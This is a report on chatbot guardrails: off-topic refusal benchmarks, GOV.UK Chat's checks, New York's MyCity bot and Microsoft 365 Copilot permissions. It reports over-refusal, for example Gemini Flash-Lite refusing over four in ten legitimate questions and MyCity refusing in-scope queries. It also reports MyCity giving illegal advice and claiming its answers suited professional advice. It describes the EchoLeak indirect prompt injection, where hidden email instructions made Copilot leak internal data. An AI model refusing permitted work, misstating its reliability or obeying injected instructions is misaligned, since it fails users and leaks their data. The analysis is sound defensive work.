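| Model and reminder | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
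| GPT-5, restate the question | 98.40% | 98.86% | 74.52% | 92.17 |
| GPT-5, focus on system prompt | 98.19% | 99.33% | 73.36% | 91.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, none | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% | 79.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, restate the question | 81.93% | 100% | 70.56% | 83.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, focus on system prompt | 56.57% | 100% | 93.81% | 71.44 |

With the system-prompt reminder, Flash-Lite refused more than four in ten legitimate questions. Its score fell by only 8.5 points, which greatly understates the harm to a real shop. Suppose the furniture shop's bot gets 950 questions about furniture and 50 that are plainly off-topic. At the rates in the table, the bot without a reminder wrongly refuses about 32 furniture questions and answers about one off-topic question. With the reminder, it refuses about 413 furniture questions and answers no off-topic ones. Even if all 50 off-topic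 questions were disguised, the reminder would prevent about 28 off-topic answers and cause about 381 more wrong refusals.

The same reminder can help in one language and do harm in another. With it, Mistral accepted slightly more on-topic questions in English (80% instead of 73%) but far fewer in Hindi (19% instead of 67%). A deployer should therefore test a reminder on its own model, in its customers' languages, with many real customer questions. Testing with off-topic questions alone would have made the Flash-Lite reminder look very successful.

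### A separate topic classifier

A provider can also train a model to stay on topic. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) describes a training dataset built for this purpose. For each sample conversation, a model writes five off-topic "distractors". In one example, a user asks a booking assistant how to get a pilot's license just after it confirms a flight.

A business that rents its model can instead put a separate classifier in front of it. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes one built at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. It takes the system prompt and the user's message together and estimates whether the message is off-topic. Because it compares the message with the system prompt, the same classifier can serve many different bots. It takes about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics card.

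The usual measure for such a classifier is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are off-topic) and recall (the share of off-topic messages that the classifier flags). Chua and colleagues' best classifier reached an F1 of 0.99 on 17,201 examples, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4o instructed to refuse off-topic questions. However, GPT-4o wrote both the training and test examples, and real customers' messages are messier.

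In *Fence*, a newer study from JPMorgan, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a small classifier for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They trained it on 250 real on-topic queries and 250 generated off-topic ones, and tested it only on real queries that people had labelled. Their main measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for on-topic and off-topic queries.

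| Classifier | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fence (Gemma-3-1B after training) | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-1B without training | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Calling every query on-topic | 0.44 | 0.77 |

The last row follows from the paper's test set of 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic queries, though the paper doesn't include it. A program that never flags anything gets 154 of the 200 right, an accuracy of 0.77, which is higher than Fence's. The program's macro F1 is low because its F1 for off-topic queries is zero. The untrained Gemma model has the same accuracy and macro F1, so it probably flagged almost nothing.

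Counts estimated from the published figures suggest that GPT-5.2 caught about 2 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 12 of the 154 legitimate ones, while Fence caught about 21 and wrongly flagged about 23. Fence is clearly better at finding off-topic queries, but it missed more than half of them and would have blocked about one in seven legitimate queries. With only 46 off-topic queries, Fence's result is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 60%.

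GPT-5.2 did badly even though the older GPT-5 refused 98% of plain off-topic questions in OffTopicEval. The prompt, which another model wrote, may be part of the reason, but the questions probably matter more. An exam question about astronomy is obviously off topic for a bank's assistant, but real customers are more likely to ask about a neighbouring product or a related tax rule. OffTopicEval's plain questions are therefore probably much easier than the ones a deployed assistant will get.

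A classifier that passes or blocks whole messages also can't handle the mixed questions that Liu and colleagues studied. If a customer's message asks about returning a scratched table and about her rights under consumer law, the classifier has to either block the returns question or let the legal one through. It works best as a first screen for obvious cases, with a threshold high enough to avoid blocking real customers, and the system prompt has to handle the rest.

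### What a topic limit protects

Lei and colleagues call the ability they measure "operational safety" and argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". They reason that a model that can't recognize an obviously off-topic question can't be trusted to follow subtler rules, and they see this failure as a sign that more important guardrails may fail too.

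The paper's results only partly support this. If off-topic refusal reflected one general capacity for control, a model that failed on obvious questions should also fail on hard ones, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse on the obvious questions than on the hard ones. The two-turn test shows that one off-topic answer makes others more likely, but not that it makes the model more likely to reveal an order or promise a refund. Supporting the larger claim would require comparing off-topic refusal with serious failures like these across many models.

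The Chevrolet episode is also a poor example for the argument. The Python script was off-topic, but it cost the dealer almost nothing. The more embarrassing offer to sell a Tahoe for $1 was on-topic, because the bot was meant to sell cars. A perfect topic filter would have blocked the script and allowed the offer. The paper cites Air Canada's chatbot as an example of the liability at stake, but the passenger in that case had asked about the airline's own fares, which was also on-topic.

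Still, an off-topic answer can be a warning sign. White told reporters that he wanted to see how general the bot was, and he and then everyone else learned from the script that it would do almost anything. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), Fullpath's chief executive learned of the prank from an automated alert about unusual traffic. Trying a few off-topic questions before launch is an easy way to check whether the system prompt restricts the model at all, though passing that test proves little.

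If the furniture shop's assistant answers an astronomy question, the main consequences for the shop are the cost of the tokens and the harm a circulating screenshot could do to its reputation. A chatbot can also damage a company's reputation without any off-topic request. Fortune (2024) reported that a delivery firm's chatbot called itself useless and the company the worst delivery firm in the world.

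An off-topic answer matters more when it gives advice that the business has no licence or competence to give. Chua and colleagues make this point about medical and legal questions, and OffTopicEval's "harmless" exam questions include clinical knowledge and professional law. A bank should care much more about refusing those than about refusing questions about prehistory, but the score counts every question equally. Disguised questions are also more likely to get wrong answers. When Lei and colleagues disguised the exam questions as banking queries, Llama-3.3's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 71.3%.

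Limiting a bot to a narrow topic also blocks many dangerous requests, because few of them concern subjects like furniture or banking. Chua and colleagues paired collections of harmful requests with ordinary system prompts, and one of their classifiers flagged 86% to 99% of the requests as off-topic, though it had been trained only to judge relevance. For a narrow bot, a topic limit therefore backs up the provider's own refusals.

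Like a turn limit, a topic filter needs an exception for people in crisis. A furniture shop's classifier will correctly mark a message about suicide as off-topic, so the shop needs to check for such messages before the filter runs and direct the people who send them to a crisis line or a member of staff.

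## GOV.UK Chat and New York's MyCity chatbot

A chatbot can give a wrong answer to an on-topic question. To make that less likely, many deployers limit retrieval to documents that they have published or checked themselves. New York City and the British government were both trying this in autumn 2023. New York put a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website, while Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the national government's website, GOV.UK, was testing one called GOV.UK Chat. New York's chatbot told employers that they could take their workers' tips, and the city shut it down in early 2026. GOV.UK Chat opened to the public a few weeks later.

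### From question to answer on GOV.UK

DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that the responsible ministry published in October 2025, describes how the system handles a question, such as whether someone who restores furniture at home has to register for VAT. Before any model sees the text, ordinary code checks it for patterns like phone numbers, email addresses and 16-digit card numbers. If the code finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.

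A language model then judges whether the question is a jailbreak attempt and outputs only a pass or a fail, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the Government Digital Service (GDS)'s own documentation for the project. GDS uses "jailbreak" broadly, for any attempt to get output outside the service's intended use.

The next step is routing, in which a model works out what the user wants and picks one of a fixed set of responses (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). A greeting, a request for advice and a question that GOV.UK can answer each get different treatment. If the question is ambiguous, the bot can ask what the user means.

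The VAT question then goes to retrieval. The software converts it into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looks for passages with similar numbers. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GDS excludes document types that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable, which leaves about 100,000. It splits these by heading into roughly 700,000 passages. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the new version goes to the search index. The system also re-ranks the results by document type so that current guidance appears above less useful material.

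In the October 2025 version, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then drafted an answer from those passages. When GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the bot gives a partial answer. The model also receives the user's earlier messages, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that clearing them before starting a new subject makes answers more accurate. Bing's broom icon served the same purpose, but clearing messages is optional in GOV.UK Chat.

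Finally, another call to a model checks the draft against a numbered list of rules. If the draft breaks none of them, the checker outputs "False | None". If it breaks the third and fourth rules, the checker outputs "True" followed by "3, 4", and the software translates the numbers into rule names. GDS keeps the full list private but gives political rhetoric, personal data and advice on anything illegal as examples of what it covers. The user sees the draft only if it passes, along with links to the pages it is based on.

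Most of what GDS has disclosed about these rules concerns the type of content in an answer, not its accuracy, so a polite answer with the wrong VAT threshold would probably pass.

### One checking call or several

GDS decided to add the output check in July 2024 because red-team testing, in which colleagues attacked the system on purpose, had exposed problems that the team didn't think it could fix by rewording the prompt (Government Digital Service, *Output guardrails*, 2024).

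The team considered making a separate model call for each rule. This would be transparent and flexible, since each check could use a different model. But with ten rules, the software would have to send each answer to a model ten times, which costs more, takes longer and uses more of the calls the provider allows. Putting all the rules in a single call avoids this, but the long prompt might make the checker less reliable, and nobody might be able to see how it reached its result. The third option was to train a model for the job. GDS expected this to be accurate, but it would need a large set of examples and periodic retraining.

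GDS chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because its tests had shown good accuracy at lower cost and it had a pilot deadline to meet. The numbered output restores some of the lost transparency by showing which rules an answer broke, but users would get one general message that didn't name the rule.

According to the decision record, false positives, where the check blocks a good answer, are a bigger concern than missed bad answers, which are "acceptable in a closed pilot". That seems right for a few thousand volunteers, but missed bad answers matter more when anyone can use the service.

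Checking a finished answer also takes time. The average answer took 10.7 seconds in the later pilots, and users were happier when GDS simulated faster ones. Many chatbots show the first words while the model is still writing the rest. GDS tested this and users liked it, but GDS would have to redesign some of its safety checks before adopting it, because users could read most of an answer before a check rejected the last sentence.

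### The British trials

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes three rounds of internal testing, followed by a test with a dozen users and a pilot for 1,000 invited people. Nearly 70% of the 157 survey responses rated the answers useful, and just under 65% expressed satisfaction. GDS still concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK. The model made things up in a few cases, mostly when questions were ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

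GDS then ran two more pilots and a quiet release to all users of the app.

| Stage | Who could use it | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Invited users | 1,000 invited | – |
| From November 2024 | Business users, through a waiting list | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| October 2025 | Testers of the GOV.UK app | 641 | 2,670 |
| From 26 March 2026, before the official launch | All app users, without publicity | over 7,800 | over 15,000 |

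The Government Digital Service (GDS) had tax officials help score the answers for the business pilot, according to its *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Some users got no answer because of how they phrased their question, so GDS added clarifying questions.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published content, and many answers failed because they were incomplete. The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

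In the app pilot, GDS analysed survey responses from 45 people, of whom 73% found the bot useful and 64% were satisfied. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could be from about 59% to 84%, so we can't conclude that the bot had become more useful since 2023. According to the ministry's record, the bot in the business pilot was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only comparable to using the site's search box.

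GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the business and app pilots, or about one in every 52 questions, and says its safeguards stopped them all. The count would not include a successful attempt that nobody noticed.

GOV.UK Chat officially launched on 14 May 2026. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says the chatbot had performed as well in the preceding weeks as in the pilot. By then the GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026).

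An outside test that month had less favourable results. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by LITRG, a group that works on tax for people on low incomes, found that the bot handled a question about bank interest well. But the bot also told testers that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. LITRG's tests suggested an accuracy below 90%, but they covered only a small sample of tax questions.

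*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, August 2026) still called the bot experimental. New users see three introductory screens, one of which warns that AI makes mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. The Government Digital Service had said in March that it would start testing ways to bring the bot to the GOV.UK website later in the year.

### What New York's bot told businesses

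The City of New York (2023) announced its chatbot in October 2023 and promised "actionable and trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including information on how to comply with regulations. The bot was open to anyone and ran on Microsoft's AI service.

In March 2024, two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and The City, asked the MyCity chatbot basic questions. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the bot said businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and so is the third except in rare circumstances. Earlier that month, the city's commissioner for small business had said "That can't happen to government" about the wrong answer that landed Air Canada in a legal dispute.

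Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online and promised fixes. The bot's web page had already warned of occasional "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city now called the bot a beta product and told visitors to double-check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Apparently the city had put the warning on the web page but not in the system prompt. The warning also fitted badly with the bot's purpose, since whether an employer can take a share of the tips is a legal question.

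The city later improved some answers, seemed to narrow the range of questions the bot would take, and made visitors accept its limitations before using it. In March 2025, it added material from 311, its general information service. By then the more visible problem was over-blocking. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) lists refusals to answer questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, all of which the bot was supposed to cover. In one set of 48 questions it should have answered, it failed to answer 23. The bot gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but gave a detailed one when the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

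The city's technology office said the bot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the wrong total, and that dividing by the number of questions asked gave 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. They also pointed out that 50 of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August rated it badly. These ratings are weak evidence, because users asked more than 2,200 questions in those months and annoyed people are probably more likely to leave a rating.

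GOV.UK Chat's 90% falls inside the auditors' range for MyCity, but the two bots may not be equally good. They answered different questions, and GDS marked incomplete answers as inaccurate, while the New York office had a separate "Room for Improvement" category. Neither percentage measures how much harm the wrong answers could do.

In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February, the city had taken the bot down.

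### What a vetted collection can and can't do

Limiting retrieval to official pages gives the model the relevant text, so it relies less on imperfect recall of its training data. The software can then link each answer to its sources. A vetted collection also keeps out strangers' text, such as the product review with hidden instructions in the furniture shop example. Because GOV.UK is public, GDS doesn't have to check which documents each user may see, unlike a company searching its internal files.

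But the limit applies only to the search. The model can still use what it learned in training, and the deployer can only instruct it not to. GDS's lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, explained under the 2024 findings that the team had used prompt engineering to make the first version rely "mainly" on the retrieved pages.

The collection may also lack the answer. Government Technology reported at MyCity's launch that the city had restricted the bot to pages from its Department of Small Business Services to prevent misinformation. Quartz pointed out that the city's website says refusing tenants because they receive rental assistance has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. If that page belonged to another department, the bot couldn't have found it, and the restriction would have contributed to misinformation because the bot answered anyway. GDS runs a similar risk because it excludes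 about six in seven GOV.UK pages, and it tells the model to give a partial answer or none when the guidance doesn't fully answer the question.

Even if one of the pages contains the answer, the search can return the wrong page. This may be why small changes in wording affected MyCity's responses so much, although a fault in how the bot recognized city topics would have the same visible effect.

A page can also be out of date. Entrepreneur found that MyCity gave a wrong answer about card surcharges after a new law had taken effect in February 2024. GOV.UK Chat's index updates as soon as a department publishes a change, but its answers can still be outdated if nobody has revised the page.

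The model can also find the right guidance but misapply it. LITRG told GOV.UK Chat about a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the winter fuel payment had to be repaid. The bot confidently said no. But repayment depends on whether total income exceeds £35,000, so other income could change the answer. The bot linked to the correct guidance and suggested checking the threshold, but only after saying no, and such links and warnings help only users who read past the initial answer.

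### Configuration or testing?

GOV.UK Chat and MyCity both searched official pages, linked to sources, rejected questions outside their scope and warned users about errors. GOV.UK Chat also has its own checks on questions and answers. New York has disclosed much less about MyCity's design, so it's unclear whether MyCity had similar checks. Microsoft's default filters look for content such as hate and violence, and wouldn't have flagged a politely worded mistake about tips. GDS's rule against illegal advice might have flagged it, but only if the checking model had learned the relevant New York labour law or been given the right page.

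The difference in testing is larger and better documented. In late 2023, both governments had a chatbot that answered from official pages and made mistakes. GDS found the mistakes in a pilot for invited users and waited more than two years before opening the service to all app users. New York learned of many of its bot's mistakes from journalists, about six months after opening it to everyone. New York's technology office told the auditors that it carries out red-teaming, but the one-page summary it produced of its 2023 test had too little detail for them to tell whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

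Better models, as well as testing, help explain why GOV.UK Chat survived. GDS started with GPT-3.5 and launched with much better models, which it partly credits for the rise in accuracy. A city that had waited until 2026 to launch a chatbot would have got some of the same benefit. The staged release clearly limited how many people received the early answers. GDS invited 1,000 people to its first pilot, whereas more than 19,000 had asked MyCity questions by September 2024, according to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024).

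## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the permissions on company files

Unlike GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files can't show warehouse staff everything it shows the payroll manager. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, handles this by searching with the access rights of the person who asks. Microsoft is the deployer, because it builds the product and runs the search. The company that buys Copilot decides who may open which file.

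### How a question reaches the files

For each question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox and documents, along with files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company files. It matches by meaning as well as by exact words. In an example from Microsoft, someone looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and Copilot also searches for words such as "excited" and "amazed".

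The SharePoint index covers the whole organization, but a file can appear in an employee's results only if she already has permission to open it. For most files, permission to view is enough.

Copilot therefore gives nobody new access rights, but it makes it much easier for people to find what they could already open. Suppose that in 2023 the furniture company's personnel department saved a spreadsheet of salaries on a SharePoint site that was open to all staff. Nobody outside the department noticed, because they had no reason to visit the site. An employee could have found the file with a keyword search if he had guessed the right keyword. With Copilot he can ask "What does Leila earn?", and the software can find a file called "comp_final_v3", pick out her row and answer.

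Over-sharing means giving people more access than their jobs require. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, attributes most of it to configuration mistakes rather than malice. Typical causes are sites open to the whole organization, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match their site's. A sharing link that works for all staff exposes less than an open site, because the file enters an employee's index only after she clicks the link.

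### Three employees and four documents

Suppose Ruth works in personnel, Leila manages the showroom and Tom works in the warehouse. Ruth has written a plan to close the showroom and given it a label that encrypts the file and lets managers view it but not copy from it. The table shows what Copilot can do with each document, depending on who asks.

| Document | Who can open it | Ruth | Leila | Tom |
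|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Everyone | Uses the text | Uses the text | Uses the text |
| 2023 salaries | Everyone, by mistake | Uses the text | Uses the text | Uses the text |
| 2026 pay review | Ruth | Uses the text | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Showroom closure plan | Ruth and Leila | Uses the text | Gives a link only | Finds nothing |

If Tom asks what Leila earns, Copilot can tell him her 2023 salary. The 2026 pay review would answer the question better, but the search leaves it out because Tom can't open it. If Leila asks about the future of the showroom, she may get a link to the plan but no summary of it.

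Copilot has followed the company's permissions in all twelve cases. The error is in the permission on the 2023 spreadsheet, and the search cannot detect that the company didn't intend that permission.

### What the company can change

The company has several ways to deal with the spreadsheet, and most of them leave Tom able to open it.

| Change | Tom asks Copilot | Tom opens the file himself | Ruth asks Copilot |
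|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gets the figures | Possible | Gets the figures |
| Restrict the file to personnel staff | Gets nothing from it | Impossible | Gets the figures |
| Label the file and add a data-loss rule | May get a link | Possible | May get a link |
| Hide the site from search | Gets nothing from it | Possible | Gets nothing from it |

Correcting the permission is the best fix, but someone has to find the file first. Microsoft supplies reports on who can open what, and automatically assesses the 100 most active SharePoint sites each week. A forgotten salary file is more likely to be on a rarely used site, so the company would probably have to run a custom assessment to find it. For a quick fix, an administrator can restrict a whole site to a named group, which overrides the existing permissions.

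A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that staff or software attach to a file or email. Some labels also encrypt the item and give each reader specific rights. Copilot summarizes an encrypted item only if the user has the right to copy text from it, which Microsoft calls EXTRACT. A user who can only view the item gets at most a link to it. Labels are easy to misuse because files don't inherit the label of the site they are on. If a company labels only its personnel site "Confidential", the salary file on that site remains unlabelled.

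A data-loss rule can stop Copilot from using the content of any item with a chosen label, encrypted or not. According to Microsoft, the item can still appear among the citations under the answer. In Tom's case, the rule would keep the figures out of the answer, but he might still see a link to the spreadsheet that contains them. The rules don't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and a change to a rule can take four hours to reach Copilot. The rules also used to miss files stored outside Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that from mid-April the rules would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company keeps them.

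The company can also hide a whole site from Copilot and from organization-wide search. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes this as a temporary measure while administrators correct the permissions. The setting is off by default, and on a site with more than 500,000 items it can take over a week to take full effect. Microsoft warns that hiding too much makes Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete. At first, Copilot could still show people files they had recently opened on a hidden site. Microsoft (2026) announced that this exception would end from late July. The change closes a gap in the restriction, but it also prevents Ruth from finding her own department's files through Copilot when their site is hidden.

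A cautious company can instead let Copilot search only an approved list of sites, as Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes. Employees can still use Copilot on files they own or have opened before. Minasyan suggests starting with a small group of users and up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. An approved list protects better against forgotten files than a list of hidden sites, because an administrator won't think to hide a site she has forgotten.

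### Withholding a document or asking the model to keep it secret

A company that builds its own assistant could instead let the software search every file with an administrator's account and write in the system prompt, "Never discuss pay with anyone outside personnel." If Tom asked about Leila's salary, the model might receive both the 2023 spreadsheet and the 2026 pay review. He would learn the figures if the model failed to follow the instruction, for example because he claimed to work in personnel.

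If the software checks Tom's rights before it adds anything to the request, the model never receives the pay review and can't quote it. The check also prevents less direct leaks. If Tom asks whether the showroom is closing and the model has the closure plan, even the answer "I can't discuss that" suggests that a plan exists. If the search leaves out the plan, he gets the same answer as he would if there were no plan.

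A data-loss rule for Copilot protects a document's content, but Copilot may still reveal that the document exists. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with an email that was labelled confidential and discussed a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Revealing this was harmless in the test because the tester had written the email himself.

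Checking access rights can also make answers worse or slower. If the software picks the ten best matches and then removes those that Tom can't open, it may be left with one poor passage. Searching only the files he can open avoids this, but can be slower. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that access and privacy controls commonly make retrieval less useful, slower or less accurate. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, would add more checks, for example on the purpose of the request and whether the user's entitlement has expired. It would also record every decision to allow or deny access, along with the document and its version. From this record, the furniture company could at least discover that Tom's answer came from the salary file.

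The check also needs to cover everyone who will read the answer. Channel Agent, an assistant for shared channels in Teams, checks only the rights of the person who asks. If Ruth used a channel that Tom belongs to and asked the agent to summarize a restricted file, Tom could read the summary. Microsoft warns the person who asks about this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off. However, a data-loss rule can't stop the agent from summarizing a labelled file.

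### Can a language model enforce permissions?

There are few independent figures on how common over-sharing is. Researchers have paid more attention to whether a language model can enforce access permissions. *ARBITER* (2025) gave models a few examples of access decisions and had them check questions, retrieved documents and answers against the user's role. On a synthetic set of roles, the system reached 85% accuracy and an F1 of 89%. The paper says that performance must improve before companies can deploy the system.

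An error rate of 15% would be far too high for payroll data, especially if many of the errors disclosed information rather than wrongly withheld it. An ordinary permission check looks up a list and gives the same result every time, even when an entry in the list is wrong. A model that considers the content might block a warehouse worker from reading everybody's salary when the list mistakenly allows it. This kind of filter therefore makes more sense as an additional check than as a replacement for file permissions.

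Other researchers alter the model's internal activity to suit the user's permissions. *Permit* (2026) tests this on about 16,000 healthcare documents with four staff roles, and compares it with baselines that include permission rules in the system prompt. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures, among other things, how often users get past the restrictions by pretending to have another role. Pretending doesn't work on a file permission, because the user would have to log in as someone else. These methods also require access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model through an API usually doesn't have.

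### EchoLeak

Checking the user's permissions doesn't help much if an outsider can get the assistant to misuse them. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could do this to Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot read the email while helping the recipient, it could follow the instructions and disclose the company's internal data to the attacker, even if the recipient didn't click on anything. The attack, which the researchers named EchoLeak, was an indirect prompt injection.

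Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's public record. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in the model's input, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's files. Copilot fetches only what the victim can open, so file permissions limited the possible damage. An attack through Tom's mailbox could have reached the 2023 salaries but not the 2026 pay review. Over-sharing makes such an attack worse, even if no employee ever asks an improper question.

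Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. The people who discovered the flaw waited until Microsoft had finished fixing it, then published their findings on 11 June, about five months after the discovery. Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

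Customers probably could have protected themselves, but few would have known they needed to. Aim Labs says that Copilot's default configuration very likely put organizations at risk, and that customers could have configured Copilot to ignore external emails or used data-loss labels. Ignoring external emails should have kept the attacker's message away from the model, while labels would have protected only the labelled data. It's not clear how completely Copilot could be made to ignore external emails in 2025, because in 2026 Microsoft described as new a control that does the same thing. itelio's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, a repost of Microsoft's notice, gives a planned rollout from June to August 2026 and says the control is off by default.

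If a shop turned it on, its staff could no longer ask Copilot to summarize a customer's complaint or find a supplier's latest quote. A company whose most sensitive work is internal might accept that limit, at least for its finance and personnel staff.

There are reasons to use the setting besides EchoLeak. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that AI agents are flawed at a basic level because they process trusted and untrusted text together, and that a lasting solution would need a new design. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed another command-injection flaw that could let an attacker obtain information from Copilot. Microsoft had again fixed the flaw before announcing it, and knew of no attacks that had used it.

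### Emails labelled confidential

In early 2026, some customers had correctly set up a data-loss rule to stop Copilot from processing emails labelled confidential, but Copilot Chat still summarized those in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. According to Office 365 IT Pros, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

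Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement to ITPro, reported in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. It said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, and that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide. The claim about access is plausible, because the user had written the emails and they were in the user's own folders. The harm was probably small compared with what EchoLeak made possible. Still, companies use these rules partly to keep certain text out of AI systems, and the rule failed for those emails. A summary can also end up in a document or presentation that other people read.

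The rule was already correct, so changing it would not have helped, and only Microsoft could repair the fault. Encrypting the emails would not have been a reliable backup either, because whoever encrypts an item always keeps the right to copy text from it. Copilot can therefore return the content to that person, who in Sent Items and Drafts is usually the user.

Customers could have detected it, however, and some did. In the Project Bunny test, which takes a few minutes, a tester writes an email about an invented project, labels it confidential, and asks Copilot about the project. Office 365 IT Pros ran the test only after the fix had arrived, and Copilot passed. A company that relies on such a rule could repeat the test every month with a labelled item in each mail folder and on each important site, using one account that should have access and one that shouldn't.

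## An experiment on filtering prompts and answers

Permissions determine which documents reach the model, while input and output filters check the text of messages and answers. Unlike off-topic classifiers, most of these filters screen for content that few businesses want from any chatbot, such as threats, sexual material or instructions for a crime.

### Word rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest filter is a list of words or patterns that ordinary code searches for. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. It works well for text with a fixed form, like the card numbers that GOV.UK Chat rejects, and badly for anything that depends on meaning. If the furniture shop blocked the word "hanging", it would reject questions about hanging a mirror and still let through any threat that doesn't use the listed words.

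A trained classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled. Microsoft's built-in filters are trained classifiers that check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each at one of four severity levels, from safe to high.

A deployer can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge whether messages are harmful. This needs no training examples, and the deployer can change the rule by rewriting a sentence, but the effect of the wording is hard to predict. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested several prompts on the same 1,400 messages. With a bare request to output 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, GPT-5.2 was 93.9% accurate. A longer prompt about content policy lowered its accuracy to 86.1% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.5% to 84.5%.

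Many filters return a score, and the deployer picks the threshold at which its software blocks the message. A lower threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more legitimate ones, so reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better filter.

### Three ways to use Jev

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, answers a developer's yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared three set-ups built around a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first used Qwen alone. The second added an input filter that blocked any prompt Jev scored at 0.50 or above.

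The third set-up was tiered. It blocked prompts that scored 0.90 or above and passed those below 0.30 straight to the model. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, Jev scored it, and the user received it only if its score was below 0.50.

The researchers used 720 harmful prompts and 250 legitimate ones. Of the harmful prompts, 520 came from AdvBench, a collection of mostly blunt requests, and 200 from XSTest, which pairs unsafe questions with safe ones that sound alarming. All the legitimate prompts came from XSTest, including one that asks how best to choke an opponent in judo.

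| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Legitimate prompts refused | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) | 0 |
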